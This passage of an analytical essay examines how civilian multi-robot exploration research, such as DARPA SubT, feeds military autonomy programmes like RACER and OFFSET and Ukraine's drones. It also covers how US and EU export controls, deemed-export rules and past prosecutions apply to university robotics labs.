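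Unlike the Belgian engineers' three projects, TAK is a military technology that became useful to rescuers. According to the Colorado Center of Excellence, anyone who develops a feature for TAK has to give it to the government, so that all government users get it free. A feature that a fire agency pays for could so end up on a soldier's phone. People who refuse military work might find that hard to accept, though a fire chief with a small budget might consider it a fair exchange.

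### Trials by armies

In 2010, eleven years before the SubT final, defence researchers in the United States and Australia held a similar contest for military scouting, the Multi Autonomous Ground-robotic International Challenge (MAGIC), in Adelaide. The robots had to map an area of 500 by 500 metres in under three and a half hours, or about 1,200 square metres a minute, and locate, classify and recognise every simulated threat in it.

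The organisers selected 12 teams and narrowed them to five finalists by testing whether their robots could map indoor and outdoor areas and hand tasks over to each other. Team Michigan won $750,000 with 14 plywood-framed robots that relied little on GPS and communicated over low-bandwidth radios. The University of Pennsylvania came second with only four people. No team reached the organisers' goal of operating without human intervention.

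The MAGIC task was close to what DARPA later asked of the SubT teams, except that the objects were called threats. All the MAGIC teams used SLAM and computer vision, and most of the finalists came from universities or had university partners. The contest is good evidence that mapping and searching carry over to the battlefield. It is much weaker evidence about fighting, because a simulated threat that stays in place until the robots find it behaves like the backpacks that SubT teams had to find.

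DARPA went further with OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes a future in which small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots. The agency aimed for swarms of around 250 robots. It held six increasingly difficult field experiments between 2017 and 2021, the last at an urban combat training site at Fort Campbell.

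A person controlling a swarm of 250 robots can't look at each one in turn and has to give orders to groups. Even with a handful of robots, the winning supervisor at SubT fell behind when one of them sent a burst of false alarms. Defense Daily's *DARPA Conducts Second Experimental Autonomous ‘Swarming’ Test* reported that DARPA devoted the round of contracts after the second experiment, at Fort Benning, to teamwork between people and swarms. Rescue services that can afford only a few robots have little need for group control.

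DARPA's funding suggests that it regarded tactics as a separate research problem from exploration. OFFSET ran at almost the same time as SubT, and Timothy Chung managed both. DARPA would have had less reason to pay for a second programme if robots that could explore a cave had needed only a few adjustments to support infantry in a town. The comparison is not exact, because the programmes also differed in their machines and aims.

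The most recent trial, on 15 October 2026, combined several of these functions. Four RACER vehicles searched for enemy targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Campbell and Slayton (2026) report in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* that satellite images helped to locate possible targets and guided the first vehicle up a hill while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a potential target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved forward to support it, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 275 metres away.

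Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes a DARPA blog post saying that four vehicles "worked as a team" as they watched the rolling landscape for enemy forces. A human operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. The article also quotes the rule that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement". The value of that approval depends on what the operator can check before giving it.

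Tom's Hardware says European allies wanted the trial, while Campbell and Slayton name US European Command, the American military headquarters for the region. The second version is more likely, because Campbell and Slayton also quote Jason Gregory, DARPA's deputy programme manager, on how a unit might use the vehicles in that command's area. The command wanted to know whether robots could go ahead of American troops and find opposing forces without endangering soldiers.

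The vehicles had satellite images to guide them, while the SubT robots entered a course that no team had seen. The vehicles also behaved more cautiously than a rescue search would allow. Three of the four waited at first, which would have been a poor way to find survivors quickly. They came from a programme on off-road driving, so the trial doesn't show that an army could use a rescue team's robots this way. Both kinds of team search an area, report a find and then let a person decide what to do about it.

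### What staged trials cannot show

A successful demonstration shows that something can work, but armies also need to know how often it fails. If a team succeeds n times in a row under the same conditions, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with those results, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That rate is 95% after one success, 26% after ten and still almost 10% after thirty. An army would therefore need dozens of runs like the one at Fort Knox, and more in towns, forests and bad weather, before it could rely on the vehicles. The defence department scheduled a separate demonstration of industry-built robotic vehicles in North Dakota for the same month, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*. Testing more vehicles in more places will help only if the organisers publish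 the failures as openly as the SubT teams did.

Repeated trials against fixed targets on a range do not help predict how the robots will fare against an opponent who learns, because the targets behave the same way on every run. People who have seen the robots a few times will know what sets them off, where they stop and how long the rest of the team waits. They may put out decoys to draw the robots away, or stay indoors until the batteries run down. The failure rate in the formula would then rise from one encounter to the next, and earlier successes would be a poor guide to it.

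Two-sided exercises come closer to combat. The soldiers try to win, so they may hide, mislead the robots or attack them. But they follow safety rules, and nobody will die if their hiding place is discovered. An army can make the test harder by letting the opposing side study the robots beforehand and use its own jammers.

Civilians are harder to include in an exercise. An organiser can hire actors to walk through a mock village carrying tools that look like weapons, but the actors will know that it is an exercise. Real residents may run from a robot in fear or approach it out of curiosity, and software that has learned from actors may misjudge both. Rescue contests have the same weakness when they use mannequins, which don't react to the robot. A rescue team can go on improving by helping at real disasters, where most of its mistakes cause delays. An army that wants similar experience with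 a robot that looks for enemies has to get it in a war, as armies in Ukraine have done with civilian drones.

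## How much civilian research adds to military capability

Ukraine's soldiers fight with machines made largely from civilian parts, so civilian technology clearly reaches armies. The effect of civilian research is harder to judge because it depends on whether armies would have exploring robots anyway. A laboratory that withholds its work deprives rescuers of some benefit, and it has little effect on the battlefield unless armies would otherwise get these robots much later or not at all.

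Delay is usually a better measure than yes or no, because an army with enough money could eventually develop most of what a university publishes. It also needs more than exploration software, such as radios that resist jamming. If its engineers work on everything at once, withholding the software delays the finished system only if the software takes longest:

delay to the army = time to replace the software − time to finish everything else (or zero, if that is negative)

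Suppose a university withholds a software package and an army needs 18 months to write a substitute. If the army also needs radios that take 24 months to get, withholding the package causes no delay, but if the radios take 12 months, it delays the army by 6 months. A volunteer rescue group with no programmers might wait years for another package. Withholding could also delay a militia longer than the army, because a militia may have no programmers and may need nothing else except drones from a shop.

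Nobody can observe what armies would have done without civilian research, but the transfer of that research to military use often leaves evidence. Researchers change jobs or start companies, and military engineers download open code and rebuild methods they have read about in papers.

### People and companies

Ali Agha led Team CoSTAR at SubT and then the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's team in RACER, DARPA's programme on off-road driving. He is now chief executive of FieldAI, which makes software for other firms' robots, according to Caltech's *Ali Agha*. FieldAI's *Our Journey* starts in 2016 with a NASA project in lava caves, which was practice for looking for life on Mars. CoSTAR followed, with up to 11 robots working together, and in 2022 the laboratory's RACER team completed all eight courses at the first attempt.

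Agha and a colleague, David Fan, left NASA to found FieldAI in 2023. Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors, describes CoSTAR's software, NeBula, as the intellectual foundation of FieldAI's models. It also says that industrial firms asked for the technology unprompted after seeing the robots work in places such as a coal mine 900 feet underground. In a joint announcement, Detroit Defense and FieldAI's defence subsidiary, FieldAI Federal, offer armed forces software based on the same models for old and new vehicles.

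Overland AI, a Seattle company, has focused on the military from the start. The U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) describes how scientists from the Army Research Laboratory met Byron Boots, then an assistant professor, at a 2018 conference where he was showing machine learning on small radio-controlled cars. They invited him to try it on military vehicles. Over the following years, the laboratory funded basic research on off-road driving and gave Boots and his students its own software to build on and data from difficult terrain. His University of Washington team won the early rounds of RACER, and he co-founded Overland in 2022.

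Boots's work with toy cars and NASA's work in caves came first, but the army and DARPA then paid for much of the work that turned them into something a soldier could use, so it would be misleading to call either a transfer from civilian research to the military. Withholding a paper would have done little, because the army was working with the people who wrote it. Declining military money, as Kuipers does, might have ended the collaboration. But the army laboratory showed its terrain problems to many university researchers besides Boots, so it could have turned to someone else, though perhaps not to someone who would win.

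DARPA's RACER programme began in 2021, and DARPA announced in January 2026 that it was ending (*RACER’s finish line*, 2026). Its main product is a set of algorithms, data and trained models that can drive any vehicle with suitable sensors. Earlier systems needed weeks of retraining for a new landscape, but Stuart Young, the programme's manager, says that RACER's engineers can now do the retraining in a day.

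Soldiers tried out this technology in autumn 2025. At Fort Hood in Texas, army engineers used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, a reconnaissance squadron used lighter vehicles as scouts in a two-sided exercise in California. Young said human scouts would otherwise have to go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory.

DARPA also says the software is "readily transferable" to farming, construction, mining and transport. It was addressing private investors, so some optimism is to be expected, but FieldAI's industrial business supports the claim. Technology developed with military money is also reaching civilians through Overland, which has tested its vehicles with California's wildfire agency by delivering food, water and batteries to firefighters.

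In August 2025 the army awarded about $15.5 million in total to Overland, Forterra and Scout AI (John (2025), in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Each company had to fit its software to an infantry vehicle that the army already owned and deliver prototypes for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. In June 2026 the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, worth nearly $20 million, to support its air defences (Williams (2026), in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). Overland won the contract through a Pentagon scheme that moves prototypes into production, according to GeekWire.

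With three suppliers under contract, the army could probably manage without any one of them, but the research behind them all may have been harder to do without. In 2024 Major General Glenn Dean, then in charge of the army's ground combat systems, said that industry was "nowhere near where people think" on off-road autonomy. Tests so far had used trails and rough roads rather than open country. Stephanie Bonk, Overland's president, told the same reporter that before RACER "there really was no focus on navigating through unstructured terrain" (Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*).

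Bonk has a product to sell, but the two accounts are consistent and suggest that RACER brought the technology forward. Because RACER was a military programme, this is evidence of what university researchers achieved with military funding. To find out what the universities added, DARPA would have had to run a second RACER with the same budget but only defence contractors.

Both companies also provide stronger evidence about how individual vehicles navigate than about how robots coordinate. Bonk (2026) writes in *Business Update* that Overland started with the intelligence of individual vehicles because this was the hardest problem. FieldAI drew more on multi-robot exploration, through CoSTAR, but it still mainly sells navigation.

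Civilian customers may soon matter more than civilian laboratories. In October 2026, FieldAI was raising $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*). The $700 million is about 45 times what the army awarded to its three companies together. A firm with this much private money can improve its software in mines and on building sites, then sell it to armies. Overland also raised $100 million in February 2026, but to expand its work with the US armed forces.

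### Open code

The US military has its own version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), called ROS-Military or ROS-M. *ROS-Military* (2018), the paper that presented it, describes progress towards autonomous vehicles that soldiers could use as "disappointingly slow" after decades of military investment. ROS-M was meant to speed up that progress by collecting reusable software in one registry. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes a community of government and industry developers who build on the open-source ROS and share packages suited to military use.

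The military also depends on ROS to some extent. Support for the last release of ROS 1, on which ROS-M was built, was due to end in 2025, so the defence department hired contractors to move its ground-robot software to ROS 2, as reported in Robotics 24/7's *DoD Chooses Stratom for Stage II of Modular Autonomy and Robotic Software*. It could have maintained the old version itself, but presumably found it cheaper to follow the civilian developers. Open code evidently saves the department work, but that doesn't show it would have no robots otherwise. Six years after the ROS-M paper, General Dean was still disappointed with off-road autonomy. ROS connects a robot's programs to each other, but someone still has to write the programs that interpret terrain data.

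An army also cannot use everything it downloads. In the U.S. Army's *Army program introduces new software for robot autonomy*, Brett Piekarski, a chief scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, says that code written by outside teams for their own robots "will not be readily transferable to Army platforms". His laboratory avoids this problem by having the teams it funds build their work into government-owned software. An army therefore gets more from a partnership than from a public repository, whose code it has to adapt itself. This supports Righetti and Boulanin's advice to judge how mature a release is.

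Some ROS users object to its military use. A post on their forum, *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, complains that the army had put sensors and software from its Robotic Technology Kernel on four of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots. The writer links the kernel, which uses ROS, to an automated gunner and to robotic combat vehicles, and suspects that someone at Boston Dynamics, Open Robotics or Clearpath helped with the Spots. All three companies signed the 2022 pledge against arming robots. The post gives no proof that any of them helped, and an army can buy a Spot and adapt it on its own.

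In Ukraine the use of open code is more direct. Righetti and Boulanin report that many Ukrainian manufacturers build their attack drones with Betaflight, free flight-control software for multirotor drones. They also report that armed groups such as Islamic State have used commercial drones for almost a decade, combining them with free software partly to get round no-fly zones.

If Betaflight's developers had closed their project in 2022, little would have changed, because manufacturers could have kept the copies they had or switched to another free program, such as ArduPilot. But if nobody had ever published free flight software, each small workshop would have had to write or buy its own, and Ukraine's cheap drones would probably have come later and cost more. So even when armies would have a technology without one laboratory's work, they may still depend on the work of the whole field.

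A laboratory that restricts its work alone gives up the benefits of openness but achieves almost none of the intended effect. The common rules that Righetti and Boulanin propose would spread that loss across laboratories, and would probably have the most effect on groups like Islamic State. So far, however, reports about such groups concern shop-bought drones and mature flight software, not programs that coordinate exploring robots.

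### Published methods

In 2022 a group at Zhejiang University in China published a paper in *Science Robotics* about ten palm-sized drones that flew together through a bamboo forest without GPS or control by an outside computer. Each drone tracked its own position with an onboard camera and other sensors, calculated a path around the stems in a few milliseconds, and broadcast that path so that the others could avoid it. The same technique could be used to look for a missing hiker under trees or for soldiers hiding there.

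The paper shows only that its method works, although it is often the first example people think of when they worry about published methods. To show that the paper had added to military capability, someone would have to find the method, or something derived from it, in an army's drones. Even then, it might be hard to tell whether military engineers had learned from the paper or just used the code, which the group also released.

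The Reuters investigation of October 2025 drew on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for evidence of what the Chinese army wants. According to the version in the Taipei Times (2025), the army is looking at drone swarms that track targets autonomously and robot dogs that scout in packs. The tender for the dogs specified much the same teamwork as SubT, but a tender shows only what a buyer wants.

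Chinese military reuse is easier to document for language models, because the buyers name the product. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that asked for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Some pilot projects were already under way. The procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so dozens is a small number, though most of those notices have nothing to do with AI. One finished product is the P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned manufacturer Norinco unveiled in February 2025. According to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), it uses DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

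These cases show that a civilian model can reach an army's suppliers quickly. They show little about exploration research, since a language model is not a method for dividing frontiers among robots. They are also a weak argument for restraint by any one company. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the American and the Chinese military use Llama, a model from the American company Meta, so an army that lost access to one open model could have tried another.

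Unitree is still the best-documented case in robotics, but it reportedly drew on research funded by the US Army, so it is also an example of military work helping a civilian company. Exploration research has military roots too. Brian Yamauchi, who in 1997 introduced the method of sending robots to frontiers, worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory.

Methods are harder to trace than people or code. Engineers can take an idea from a paper without citing it, and two groups often have the same idea independently. Several SubT finalists used frontiers, so withholding one team's paper would not have kept the technique from an army. A citation in a military patent would show that its inventors knew about a method, but not how long they would have needed to think of it themselves.

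### Robot teams in Ukraine

Ukraine has more reason than most countries to adopt any technology that works, because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that front-line units often have 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Robots have taken over some of the soldiers' work. If research on autonomous exploration were already adding much to military capability, one would expect to see this in Ukraine.

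People have controlled the robots in the assaults that journalists describe. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three armed drones and two armed ground vehicles to kill five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillya and hidden in some small buildings. The drones and ground vehicles worked together only because their operators coordinated them. Ukraine now has several thousand ground vehicles, most of which started out carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded.

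The Ukrainians have dealt with jamming mostly by finding better ways to keep operators connected to their robots. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot affect, now make up 70% of those used by the National Guard, up from about 20% (Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*). Operators of ground vehicles rely on Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink can be disrupted, but that its rapid frequency changes made the operation near Dobropillya possible. With a cable or satellite link, an operator can make the decisions that a SubT robot had to make for itself beyond the last relay.

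Ukrainian soldiers also combine machines quickly. In September 2026 they used heavy drones to carry attack robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's soldiers cracked problem US chased for 30 years*, reports that they went from the idea to combat in ten days. No research programme works that fast. This is good evidence that soldiers under pressure will devise solutions without waiting for a laboratory, but they could do it only because the drones, motors and radio links already existed. Civilian industry has so far contributed a great deal to Ukraine's robots and, as far as outsiders can see, much more than research on robot teams that explore by themselves.

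Drones show some early signs of teamwork. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) reserves the word "swarm" for drones that exchange information and redistribute the work when some are lost, and calls a hundred drones on fixed routes a salvo. By that standard, neither Russia nor Ukraine has a swarm at scale. Russia launches hundreds of drones with little coordination between them, while Ukraine has coordinated small groups of three to 25. In June 2025 Ukraine struck Russian air bases with 117 drones that did not coordinate with each other, because people had spent 18 months planning the operation.

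Some of Ukraine's small drone groups run software from Swarmer, a company that licenses it to drone manufacturers. An operator defines the mission and the area, and the drones can then divide scouting and attack between them, change their routes and react to losses. Exploring robots divide up frontiers in a similar way, although the drones' task may end in a strike. In early 2026 Swarmer reported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or roughly 4,500 a month. If that figure is accurate, the software is in regular use, but the total doesn't show how much the drones decided for themselves, and Swarmer has an interest in reporting a large number.

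The best official account from 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control*, published on 6 November, describes a system for deliveries. An operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes for a group of cargo drones so that they do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. One person watches them all on a single screen, switches between them with a click and steers by hand only in the last few minutes. This is similar to the role of the CERBERUS supervisor at SubT, but these drones fly to a place somebody has already chosen and do not have to explore it.

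The ministry says that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month by using the system. The battalion may also have received more drones, or had better weather or less fighting. A comparison with similar battalions that did not have the system would help to separate these causes. If their deliveries rose by 60% in the same month, for example, the system would account for an increase of only 25%:

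2.0 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25

If the other battalions' deliveries did not change, the system could account for the whole doubling. The ministry could test this fairly by giving the system to randomly chosen battalions first, although a country at war may not want to make the others wait.

Autonomy will probably become more valuable if operators start losing contact with their robots. Tollast says that Russia and China are working on ways to block Starlink without Russia's expensive, truck-sized jammers. He expects Ukraine to work hard on fully autonomous ground vehicles, as both sides already do on autonomous aerial drones, and thinks it will probably succeed. Shell-torn ground is still very difficult for a machine to cross, and RACER's university teams worked on this kind of problem. A laboratory that looked only at today's assaults could therefore underestimate how much its research will add to military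 capability in a few years.

Even a perfect test in Ukraine would measure only what the software adds to a battalion, not whether Ukrainian engineers could have written it without civilian research. The engineers know most about that, so a historian could ask them which papers and packages they used, what they would have done without each one, and how many more months the work would have taken. Their answers would be guesses, and some would be secret, but they would be better evidence of what would have happened without civilian research than another list of military robots with civilian origins.

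## What export controls cover and what they miss

To stop a foreign army from getting exploration robots, a government can require exporters to get a licence before they send the machines, software or know-how abroad. Some controls use a list that describes goods by what they can do, such as a drone that can fly for three hours, and exporters check their products against it. End-use controls cover ordinary goods if the exporter knows, or the government has warned them, that an army or a weapons programme will use them. Lists are easier to apply because features such as flight time can be measured, but they go out of date sooner than end-use controls. End-use controls work only if sellers know their buyers, which they may not when robots are sold online, as Unitree's are on Amazon.

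The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department keeps the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage. Exporters need the department's approval to send these items to most destinations, including many allies. The Commerce Department's list covers dual-use goods and less sensitive military ones, and whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the country and the buyer.

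### How the American lists treat drones

As of July 2026, Category VIII of eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* covers aircraft. Entry VIII(a)(5) covers drones specially designed to incorporate another item on the list, and VIII(a)(16) covers aircraft that carry weapons or are built to deliver them. An ordinary search drone fits neither. It is harder to tell whether one falls under VIII(h)(12), which covers flight control and management systems that give drones "swarming capability".

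An older wording, which Florida International University's *Unmanned Aircraft Vehicles and Systems* still quotes, required only that drones interact "to avoid collisions and stay together". Any team of rescue drones has to avoid collisions, and drones that relay each other's messages have to stay within radio range, so the old wording could have covered almost all rescue drone teams.

The current text is narrower. The drones must operate without human input, interact to avoid collisions, fly in formations and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment". Armed drones that coordinate their targeting also qualify. If an unarmed system has to meet every condition, search drones that spread out to separate frontiers may fall outside the entry because they don't fly in formation. But drones that sweep a hillside in a line to find a missing walker do fly in formation, and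 a drone that turns back from a blocked corridor is adapting to its surroundings.

The entry does not require a weapon or a military customer. It also isn't limited to parts "specially designed for aircraft controlled in this category", as some neighbouring entries are. If a flight controller is on the list, the drone that carries it may be too, because VIII(a)(5) covers drones specially designed to incorporate listed items.

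The State Department revised the Munitions List in 2025 without changing the swarming entry. Its January interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), and its August final rule changed only the aircraft category's entries on parts for certain advanced aircraft and on test models and tooling, along with some notes. The narrower definition of swarming must have come from another amendment.

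Two more entries could apply to a drone that began as a rescue project. One covers flight controls that automatically change course to reduce the risk from hostile threats, as a drone might if its planning software accounted for the risk of being seen. The other covers aircraft developed with defence department funding, unless, for example, the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military use. A university that builds search drones for DARPA therefore has good reason to ask for that wording in its contract.

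Most commercial drones come under the Commerce Department's entry 9A012, for non-military drones that can fly under control beyond the operator's sight, as exploring drones do when they turn a corner. Until January 2026, exporters needed a licence to send drones in this entry anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The entry covered drones that could fly for at least an hour, and drones that could fly for 30 minutes and cope with gusts of 46.3 km/h. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2026) then let exporters send the 30-minute type without a licence to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group.

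In August, a final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security went much further, raising the threshold for national security controls to three hours of flight and dropping the wind test (BIS, 2026). Few battery-powered drones can fly for that long. According to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, exporters can now send drones below the threshold to most countries without a licence if the drones' range is under 300 kilometres. The bureau kept the stricter controls for drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, regardless of flight time, because an adversary could buy a cheap drone just to remove an expensive sensor.

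The same rule tightened some controls. Another law firm, WSGR, notes that many drones with short flight times that used to fall outside 9A012 are now covered if they can fly beyond the operator's sight. Their sellers have to watch for military buyers in countries such as China, Cambodia and Venezuela.

If a drone's maker adds even one feature for a military customer that a civilian product would not have, the drone also needs a review under 9A610, a stricter entry for military aircraft. This complicates the case for developing rescue and military robots together. If a company added a radio-silence mode for an army, it might have to treat the same model as military when a foreign fire brigade ordered it. The company could make two versions, but would then share less of the development cost between them.

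### Ground robots, maps and sensors

The controls on the rest of a robot team are patchier:

| Part of the team | US Munitions List | Commercial control lists |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robots | Covered if armed, armoured or fitted with military mission systems | No counterpart to 9A012 |
| Mapping software | Covered if directly related to a listed military item | No general entry for SLAM |
| Lidar | Some military types | A few specialised types |
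| Thermal cameras | Some military types | Cameras above certain performance limits |

The Munitions List's category for ground vehicles applies whether a vehicle has wheels, tracks or legs, and whether a person or a computer drives it. In the interim rule of January 2025, the Department of State added that exporters must check vehicles against this category even if the public calls them "robots". An unarmed robot dog with ordinary cameras falls outside the category. The category also covers kits that turn listed military vehicles into driverless ones, but it has no entry for swarming. The same program for dividing frontiers among robots might need State Department approval when it steers drones in formation, but no licence when it sends robot dogs through the same building.

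Robots that look for explosives face more restrictions. The Munitions List covers equipment, expressly including robots, that is specially designed to detect or handle mines and improvised bombs. Engineers building an American counterpart to AIDED, the Belgian engineers' mine-finding project, would have to check this entry even if their only customer were a humanitarian group. In its final rule, the Department of State confirmed that the entry does not cover some bomb disposal tools, such as a device that disables a bomb with a jet of water, but it declined to exclude them by name.

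The closest thing to a specific control on mapping software was a temporary one that the United States introduced in 2020. It applied to certain programs for training neural networks to pick out objects in geospatial images and point clouds, the sets of measured points that a lidar produces. It would not have covered a robot that only ran a trained network or built a map.

The commercial lists cover lidar under entry 6A008, which includes equipment for use in space, equipment for surveying shallow seabeds from the air, and equipment that combines coherent detection with extremely fine angular resolution. The lidar on a SubT robot, which timed ordinary laser pulses, would not normally fall into any of these groups. Category XII of the Munitions List covers military fire control, laser, imaging and guidance equipment. The Department of State (2016) rewrote it to describe more precisely which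 items it still covered.

Thermal cameras matter more to rescuers because they show a person's body heat in darkness. The commercial entry for them, 6A003, generally leaves out cameras that take no more than nine images a second. At nine images a second, a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves about 1.1 metres between images. That is good enough for a slow search of a field, but a fast drone inside a building would do better with a faster camera, which may bring back the licence requirement that the August rule removed.

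### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU

The US and EU control lists share entry numbers such as 9A012 and 6A003 because both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member states, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and then put them into national law. The main reasons for common lists are commercial as well as military. When the United States adopted changes agreed in 2011, including one to 9A012, the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) explained that this gave American companies "a level playing field" with competitors in other member states.

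Wassenaar's munitions list covers drones and ground vehicles designed or modified for military use, but has no separate entry for swarming. The United States used Wassenaar's thresholds for commercial drones until 2026. Wassenaar's lists have no general entries for SLAM or for civilian ground robots that explore.

Members can change the lists only by consensus, so Russia can block a control aimed at its own imports. Members have agreed on few substantial additions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain, responded by putting blocked proposals into national law. The EU then updated its own list, effective November 2025. The main additions were quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and certain 3D printers, which are of little use to a robot team. The United States has since eased its controls on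 drones through its two 2026 rules, which carry out a presidential order to promote exports.

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence to send listed dual-use goods, software or technology out of the Union. A general authorisation covers exports of most listed items to a small group of close partners, such as Japan and the United States. Under a catch-all clause, unlisted goods also need a licence if the authorities say they may be for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities.

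That catch-all has a gap that matters for scouting robots. The regulation defines military end use as putting goods into listed military items, or using them to develop, produce or maintain such items. A civilian robot dog with a rifle mounted on it fits that definition quite well. If soldiers send the same robot unmodified to map a building, it is hard to say that they have put it into a listed military item. Sanctions can close the gap for a particular country, as the EU's ban on drone exports to Russia does, but only once they are adopted.

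The regulation exempts technology that is in the public domain and "basic scientific research". The second exemption covers work that seeks new knowledge and is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A theorem about how robots should divide a graph probably qualifies. A search drone for fire brigades has a practical aim, so its designers would have to publish their work and rely on the public domain exemption. American law exempts more, because fundamental research can include applied engineering as long as the results are meant for open publication.

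### A laboratory with a foreign student

Under American law, a laboratory that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. Students with permanent residence do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

Suppose a US university builds four search drones that coordinate with each other. Each flies for 40 minutes and carries an ordinary lidar and a slow thermal camera that falls outside 6A003. One of the programmers is a doctoral student from India on a student visa, and a rescue service in Chile wants the finished drones. The answers depend mainly on whether the flight controller meets the definition of swarming:

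| Event | If only 9A012 applies | If the swarming entry applies |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes its code | No licence | No licence if the code comes from fundamental research |
| A sponsor can block publication | Controls apply, but this student needs no licence | The student needs a State Department licence |
| The student sees unpublished code | No licence | Uncertain, so the laboratory should ask first |
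| The drones go to Chile | No licence, after checks on the buyer | State Department licence |

The university can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" decision to get an official answer about swarming. It should ask early, because every later step depends on the answer.

The Commerce Department doesn't control published software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, so armies can read it as well as students. Voluntarily restricting access, as Righetti and Boulanin recommend for risky code, could therefore bring the software back under control. State Department rules also exempt fundamental research at American universities, but publishing listed technical data outside that exemption is risky. In a dispute over files for 3D-printed guns, the State Department argued that people needed its permission before putting such data online.

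If a company sponsoring a project can veto publication, the work stops being fundamental research, and the code falls under whichever list describes it. The company may still review a paper for a short time to protect a patent or remove its own secrets. A government sponsor can also end the work's status as fundamental research by limiting who may work on the project or see the results. Losing that status changes little for a drone that can fly for 40 minutes, since the Commerce Department now controls the related technology only for anti-terrorism reasons. An Iranian student would need a licence, but an Indian student would not. If the swarming entry applies, any foreign student needs one.

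**Unpublished flight code.** The Commerce Department's rules exempt software that arises during fundamental research, even before it is published, as long as the laboratory intends to publish it. A module that a professor keeps back for a start-up company loses the exemption. An autopilot supplier's source code that the laboratory received under a confidentiality agreement isn't exempt either, because it didn't come from the laboratory's research. The State Department's exemption is less clear about work in progress. The department has a separate exemption for university staff, but it covers only full-time employees, which excludes most students.

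FIU explains that a foreign student operating a dual-use drone does not normally count as a deemed export. The student would have to learn how the controlled technology works, for example by installing, maintaining and repairing the drone as well as operating it, or by reading design information. Drones in the Commerce Department's military series are an exception, because simply operating one can count.

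Publishing the code does not exempt the drones from export controls. The drones in the example do not need a licence under 9A012 to go to Chile, but the laboratory still has to check who will use them. If it replaced their thermal camera with a faster one covered by 6A003, it would probably need a licence. In some countries, the army or national police run the rescue service, and American rules count both as military users. The same drones could therefore need a licence if they were going to a rescue team in Cambodia.

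The same laboratory in the EU could usually share listed code with a foreign student who lives there, because the EU has no general rule on deemed exports. It might need a licence to email the code to that student if they left the EU after graduating.

### Prosecutions

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, broke these rules while working on a US Air Force contract. The project used plasma devices to control the flight of drones. Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to the project's technical data and took some of it on a trip to China in 2006. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was subject to controls.

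A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List. A professor who makes an honest mistake about the meaning of "formations" is therefore at much less risk of conviction than one who ignores the export office, but can still face civil penalties.

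A more recent case involved flight software. Jonathan Soong worked for the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit contractor to NASA, where he handled licences for software owned by the US Army. One program analysed flight data to model how an aircraft responds to its controls. Soong sold it through an intermediary to Beihang University in Beijing, which he knew was on a US list of restricted buyers, partly because of its work on military drones. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to 20 months in prison. In 2025 prosecutors declined to charge the association, which had reported the offence and cooperated.

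Both men knew they were breaking the rules, and both cases involved data or software that was not public. The cases show that the law can be enforced against laboratories as well as arms dealers. They are little help in judging what would happen to researchers who publish exploration code openly, because publishing it is mostly legal.

### Should the controls be wider?

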